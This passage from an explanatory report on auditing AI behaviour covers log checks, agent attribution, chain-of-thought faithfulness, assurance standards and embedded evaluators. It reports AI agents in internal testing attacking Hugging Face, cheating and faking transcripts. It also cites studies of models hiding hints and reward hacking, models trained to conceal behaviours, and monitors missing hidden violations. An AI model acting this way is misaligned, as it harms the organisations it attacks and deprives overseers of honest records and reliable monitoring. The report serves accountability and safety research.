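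This is the closest equivalent to reperformance, and it is well suited to checking whether a provider ran the model it advertised, which users otherwise have to take on trust. It is less useful for detecting a small, deliberate edit, because a word swapped for another that the model found nearly as probable may look like an ordinary near-tie. The auditor also needs a log that contains the answer, and either the weights or a trusted party who has them.

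### Working from outputs alone

Sometimes only the output survives. For example, an agent's report may pass through email and a company's ticketing system and lose details of which agents wrote it and when. Nian and colleagues argue that this will be common wherever several companies' systems handle the same work, because no single company has the whole record.

Researchers have experimented with a method called implicit execution tracing. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of the agent's words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the register of keys can later slide a window along the finished text, see which agent's pattern fits best at each point, and look for places where the pattern changes.

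The researchers tested this on groups of four to six agents that passed work along in a chain, around a central agent or down a tree. The method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 81.4 to 84.3 per cent, and it recovered the order in which the agents' contributions appeared well.

A method that attributes tokens to agents with 85 per cent accuracy would misattribute about 150 tokens in a 1,000-token report. That may be good enough to decide which company to question first. It would be weak evidence for blaming one company for one sentence, particularly near the boundary between two agents' contributions, where the method has the least text to work with.

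When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's "agent-level attribution" was between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives they tried. The method identifies agents much less well in this hardest setting, but the results don't show that accuracy fell from 85 per cent to 23, because the 85 per cent is for tokens and the two measures have different names. If the agent-level measure means what its name suggests, an auditor who blamed an agent on this evidence would usually be wrong.

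The auditor needs no log, but she does need the planted patterns, which are themselves a record that the operator hid in the text. They resemble the canaries that a newspaper might put in its articles, and they are no help with text that an agent wrote before anyone installed the system. The operator also controls the software that plants the patterns, so a dishonest operator could presumably use the wrong agent's key.

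The method can recover the order of the agents' contributions to the final text, but not how they communicated. Nian and colleagues say it can neither check whether an agent obeyed a policy nor repair a record that someone altered. For instance, if an agent needed approval before sending the report, the wording wouldn't show whether the agent had it.

Identifying the model is harder without planted patterns. When Hugging Face published its first account, it had more than 17,000 recorded events, far more evidence than a single report or email would provide, and it still could not tell which model was behind them.

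### Asking the model to explain itself

An auditor can question a model as she would the repair company's manager, but its answers are weaker evidence than his. The manager was there when sales fell in the autumn, whereas a model in a new conversation has no memory of the one being audited. It can only read the log, if she provides it, and offer an explanation that fits.

A model can lack memory of its own actions even in the middle of a task. In the Hugging Face incident, resets erased part of what some agents had done, while their messages stayed on the board. METR found an agent whose reasoning referred to messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Any account it gave of its conduct would have been sincere but incomplete.

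Reasoning that a model writes while it works is better evidence than an interview afterward. Many recent models write such reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. METR relied on it to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were often frank, writing about cheating and faking their transcripts, and many recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR searched for agents that were planning to falsify their reasoning and found none.

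The models may be this frank because OpenAI tries to avoid training them on their chains of thought. METR suggests that they may therefore have learned to write them without regard to whether a scorer might read them. If a developer rewarded models for reasoning that looked good, their chains of thought could become less informative without any visible change in behavior.

Models' stated reasoning can also leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. They also trained a model in settings where it could get a high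 score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do so on almost every question, but in five of the six settings it mentioned this in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

A missing explanation is much weaker evidence than a stated one. If hints influenced half of a model's answers and its reasoning mentioned them in a quarter of those cases, 43 per cent of the answers without any mention would still have been influenced. The auditor started at 50 per cent, so she has learned very little. When the reasoning mentions the hint, she has a specific lead that she can test by removing the hint and running the question again.

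These measurements are from older models, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the *AuditBench* experiments, models trained to deny their hidden behaviors usually concealed them from an AI agent in ordinary conversation. The Hugging Face agents were far more open, but their case doesn't show how often agents omit a motive. Chen and colleagues knew what had influenced each answer because they had planted it. METR didn't know what had influenced the agents, so it could count the motives they wrote down but not the ones they left out.

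Readers outside the company usually can't examine the reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no direct quotations from the reasoning. METR's report includes some, but only as many as OpenAI allowed.

### Evidence about the event or about the reconstruction

One view is that reconstructing behavior is ordinary audit work. Reperformance, inquiry and analytical procedures are standard, and auditors can rebuild lost books from bank statements. METR's timestamps fit this view well because they are estimates whose error METR measured and published.

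The opposing view is that an auditor who reconstructs behavior tests her own reconstruction. When she re-runs a prompt, she learns how the system responded that day, with her settings. When an AI system summarizes a thousand transcripts for her, she may be checking whether the summary is consistent with itself. This difficulty is easy to miss in the comparison with financial audits, because 200,000 plus 900,000 gives the same total no matter who adds them or when.

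The objection is right about many claims about events. A reconstruction can be internally consistent and still be wrong, as the reconstructed figure of 900,000 in sales was after the fire. It becomes evidence of what happened when it is checked against a record that the auditor did not use to build it. OpenAI's discovery of credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced was such a check, and so were the 20 exact times, although those came from the company under investigation. A re-run alone does not provide this check.

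The objection is much weaker for claims about tendencies. An auditor who wants to know what a model would do with a certain prompt does not need the original event, and 50 new answers are more relevant than one old one. Like any evaluator, she still has to consider whether her prompts resemble the situations the claim covers and whether the model has changed.

| Method | Claims about events | Claims about tendencies |
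|---|---|---|
| Surviving logs | Good evidence that particular actions happened, especially where another organization's records match; can't show that nothing else happened | Show how the system behaved in situations that arose, which may be unusual ones |
| Exact replay, or a token-by-token check | Good evidence that the stated model could have produced the logged answer; no evidence that the exchange took place or that the log is complete | A single observation under known conditions |
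| Re-runs that can give different answers | Show that an event was plausible; a failure to reproduce it seldom refutes it | The most relevant evidence of the five, if the prompts resemble the situations in the claim |
| Outputs alone | Can suggest which agent wrote a passage, if the operator planted a signal beforehand | Very little |
| The model's own explanation | Reasoning written at the time can support a finding about motive; a later explanation is only a lead | Can suggest an influence to test with re-runs; silence is weak evidence that there was none |

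## What assurance is possible without a ledger

An auditor has to turn her logs, tests and reconstructions into a signed opinion. Accountants call this work assurance, and a financial audit is only one form of it. They also examine pollution figures, computer security and other subjects that have no double-entry books, usually under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information.

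Reasonable assurance, the level that a financial audit gives, ends in a positive opinion such as "the company followed its policy in March". A practitioner giving limited assurance does less work and reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest otherwise.

### Assurance without double entry

The repair company can't weigh the carbon dioxide from its vans. To prepare a greenhouse-gas statement, it multiplies the fuel they burned by an emission factor, a published figure for the gas released per litre. For diesel this is about 2.7 kilograms, so 20,000 litres produce

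20,000 × 2.7 = 54,000 kilograms

of carbon dioxide. The auditor can trace the 20,000 litres to suppliers' invoices, which the financial ledger also lists. Emissions from making the company's spare parts are harder to check, because it may know only what it spent on the parts and an industry average per unit of money. The IAASB's standard for these statements, ISAE 3410, has the auditor warn readers that the figures are inherently uncertain because scientific knowledge of emission factors is incomplete.

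AI systems have no emission factor. Nobody can multiply a month's requests by a published rate to get the number of harmful answers.

A newer standard, ISSA 5000, replaces ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It covers all sustainability information, including water use, workplace injuries and plans to cut emissions. Each topic has its own records in place of a ledger. For injuries, an auditor can compare the company's accident book with its insurance claims. A plan to halve emissions by 2035 is more like a claim about an AI system's tendencies, because it concerns events that haven't happened. The auditor can test whether the plan's assumptions are reasonable and can warn, in a section of the report on inherent limitations, that the actual result may differ.

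Businesses that hand their payroll or data storage to another company want to know whether that company's controls work. American accountants assess those controls in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports cover matters such as security and privacy.

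Without a ledger, an auditor can rely on the company's description of its system and on lists of the occasions when each control should have operated. Suppose a payroll provider promises to remove departing employees' access within a day, and 200 people left during the year. The auditor gets the list of leavers from the personnel department and checks a random 60 against the access system. If all 60 lost access on time, she can put the failure rate at no more than about 5 per cent. Her report names the system and period it covers, may exclude subcontractors' controls, and includes a warning that controls that worked then could fail later. It does not give an opinion on whether every payslip was right.

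The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, reports that the European Commission modeled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance.

For content moderation, the Act creates something close to a ledger. A platform that removes a post must give the user its reasons and send a copy to a public database. An auditor could collect these notices from users and check that each one appears in the database. But the database doesn't list the harmful posts that a platform left up.

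These auditors judge compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain anything they could not audit. According to Brown, accounting firms handled questions about procedures well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. Each firm had to develop some of its own criteria.

### Three views of auditing AI behavior

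Reilly takes the most pessimistic view in *AI leaves no audit trail*. He writes about accountants who use AI to examine accounts, but his objection would also apply to an audit of an AI system. He argues that an audit needs evidence that "a new pair of eyes" can follow and replicate. He considers machine learning a black box whose software keeps changing, so an auditor could not explain how it reached an answer. He recalls the head of a medical-imaging company telling him that regulators would not approve a device that relied on machine learning.

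That example is out of date, because the US Food and Drug Administration has since authorized hundreds of such devices. A model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so a regulator can test the version on sale. Reilly also treats a missing explanation as a missing record. A mail gateway can show that an agent sent an unapproved email even if nobody can explain why it did. His objection is stronger for general promises about behavior, since an auditor who can't explain a system has little basis for predicting how it will respond to an untested request.

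Brown thinks auditors already have the framework they need. He argues that a financial audit works because of the relationship between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, and that this relationship doesn't depend on the subject. ISAE 3000 sets out the relationship and distinguishes the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner and the people who rely on the report. One organization may hold several of these roles, but the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party.

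The standard also requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor can't assess whether a hiring tool is "fair", but can assess whether its selection rates for two groups differ by less than a stated amount. Brown blames the difficulty of auditing AI mainly on missing criteria for good behavior, not on missing records. His company, BABL AI, sells such audits and lobbied for the Digital Services Act rules to follow ISAE 3000, so he has an interest in the framework's success.

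Brown acknowledges that accountants haven't settled how to apply the standard to stochastic systems, whose outputs vary between runs, or how many outputs make a sufficient sample. Sampling theory helps with sample size, since 3,000 random prompts without a failure are enough to support a limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. It is still unsettled who chooses the prompts and the tolerable rate. *A new frontier* describes one answer, "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first considers its own risks, which helps determine the criteria. A vendor could use that process to avoid the hardest questions.

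An engagement under ISAE 3000 can still need records, because a practitioner should accept it only if she expects to be able to get the evidence for her conclusion. She can produce evidence about a hiring tool's selection rates by running the tool, but she can get evidence about the emails an agent sent last March only if someone kept a record at the time.

People who design logging systems want companies to set up the record before the events it will cover. Zhao's proof about an agent's own log implies that companies must do this, and that the record must be independent. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest levels of confidence for companies with records of this kind. They also want auditors to look for withheld information by accounting for computing power, sampling logs at random and comparing public documents with private ones.

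Building such records takes time and money, and companies may build whatever is easiest to check, as Power warned. No record can show what a model will do next year.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels rather than waiting for complete records. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues also estimate the costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

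| Level | Access and records | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate, months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; some training data; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
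| 3. High, several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed logs and compute accounting; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high, continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; hardware inspections; several independent audit teams; unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

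They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be by mid-year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

That forecast looks optimistic for level 3, which relies partly on cryptographic proof of training. So far, such proof is practical only for small models or light fine-tuning. The proposed level 3 conclusion that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold is more realistic, because compute accounting would have to rule out only large runs.

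#### Why they audit the company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it. An auditor might examine the company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal one. The company might change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the same weights behave differently. Components that are safe separately might be unsafe together. The public service might be secure while the servers that store the weights are easy to break into, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

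The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in internal testing, so an accurate audit of the product OpenAI was selling could still have missed the danger. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final model shortly before release could not have caught it. The paper adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

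Without a ledger, auditors have to look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who can approve a release. Governance information also helps an auditor decide how far to trust other evidence. If staff had an incentive to make a safety report look good, the auditor has reason to test the report more rigorously.

### What auditors can inspect in 2026

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate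 frontier AI*, 2026).

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor must get reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The right to these materials gives the auditor strong access to whatever records the developer has, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a log of what a model did. The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to read it.

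In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description lists records that an auditor could demand. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the oversight is voluntary.

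So far, the most detail comes from the companies' own arrangements for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

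A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). According to a list from OpenAI quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, depending on their needs. They can also talk to researchers and engineers. METR can examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it.

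*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms, stating that Transluce's six-week access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and at least one internal-only model, but can't publish results about internal-only models. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declines, which is valuable because it tells readers what evidence Transluce sought but didn't get.

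#### Claims and the records they need

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The pilot will test four such claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to undermine its developer's control. The tests used in financial audits can help identify what evidence each claim would need.

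| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Scoring rules, training data and checkpoints for every stage of training |
| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | All the tests, including abandoned ones, and a reliable scoring method |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A complete list of internal runs, matched with an independent count, and a reliable way to read them |
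| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Examples planted to test the monitors, though these may not resemble reasoning that a model tries to hide |

The claim about internal use is the hardest to support because it covers every run. The records OpenAI has listed are for the first stage of the pilot and include behavior its monitors flagged. A flagged attempt could refute the claim, but an absence of flags could support it only if Apollo also knew which runs the monitors had covered and what they tended to miss.

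#### What the evaluators may publish

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Financial auditors treat a manager's spoken explanations and refusals in a similar way.

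Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that assessors can't read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

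Control over publication is also in dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports.

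OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between levels 1 and 2 of the AI Assurance Levels. The assessors get some of the internal records that level 2 requires, but each examines only part of the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more.

### Three kinds of opinion

An auditor could give an opinion on a developer's controls, on a bounded claim about its system, or on the system's behavior in general.

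| | Controls | A bounded claim | Behavior in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "The company tested every version before release from January to March" | "Version 7 fails on at most 0.1 per cent of prompts from this set" | "The assistant is safe" |
| What the auditor samples | Releases, approvals and alerts | Prompts from a defined set, or entries in a closed record | Nothing she can list |
| Strongest justified opinion | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance, if the evidence fits the claim | None |
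| Main weakness | Good procedures can still produce a model that misbehaves | Says little about other versions or other prompts | No agreed criteria and no defined population |

Opinions on controls are the most familiar to accountants. NTIA collected a suggestion that public companies working on AI should assess their own controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment, as they do for financial reporting. The Illinois audit comes close to this. These opinions also stay valid for longer. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about governance goes out of date slowly, unlike assurance about a model, which goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards.

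An auditor can sometimes learn about a model's behavior by testing a control. Suppose she plants 100 known violations in the transcripts that a monitor reads, and it catches 90. If it also catches 18 real violations in March, the true number for that month is probably about 20. But if the model hides its real violations well enough that the monitor catches only 30 per cent of them, the true number is about 60. The estimate depends on how closely the planted violations resemble the real ones.

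For a bounded claim, the auditor and the developer have to agree on the terms before she starts, as Zhao asks for claims about agents. They also have to agree on a tolerable failure rate. Published examples of this work are still scarce. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it and found that 65.5 per cent proposed or discussed a method instead of applying an existing one.

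An auditor cannot support the claim that an assistant is safe by offering only limited assurance. Limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance, but ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria and available evidence for both. None of the example conclusions from Brundage and colleagues claims that a system is safe, even at level 4. Only the level 1 example is mainly about what a system can do, and its conclusion is that a three-week test found no evidence of a particular ability.

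A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence about part of the accounts says so in a qualified opinion, or gives no opinion if the gap is serious enough. An auditor of an AI system could do the same within a single report. For the assistant, she might give reasonable assurance that the company tested all 14 versions released from January to March, after comparing its list with the identifiers in customers' own logs, and that version 7 fails on at most 0.1 per cent of prompts from a set that covers English and Spanish. She would state that she has no opinion on other languages, deleted chats or later versions, so a customer with French-speaking users would know that she had not tested the assistant in French.
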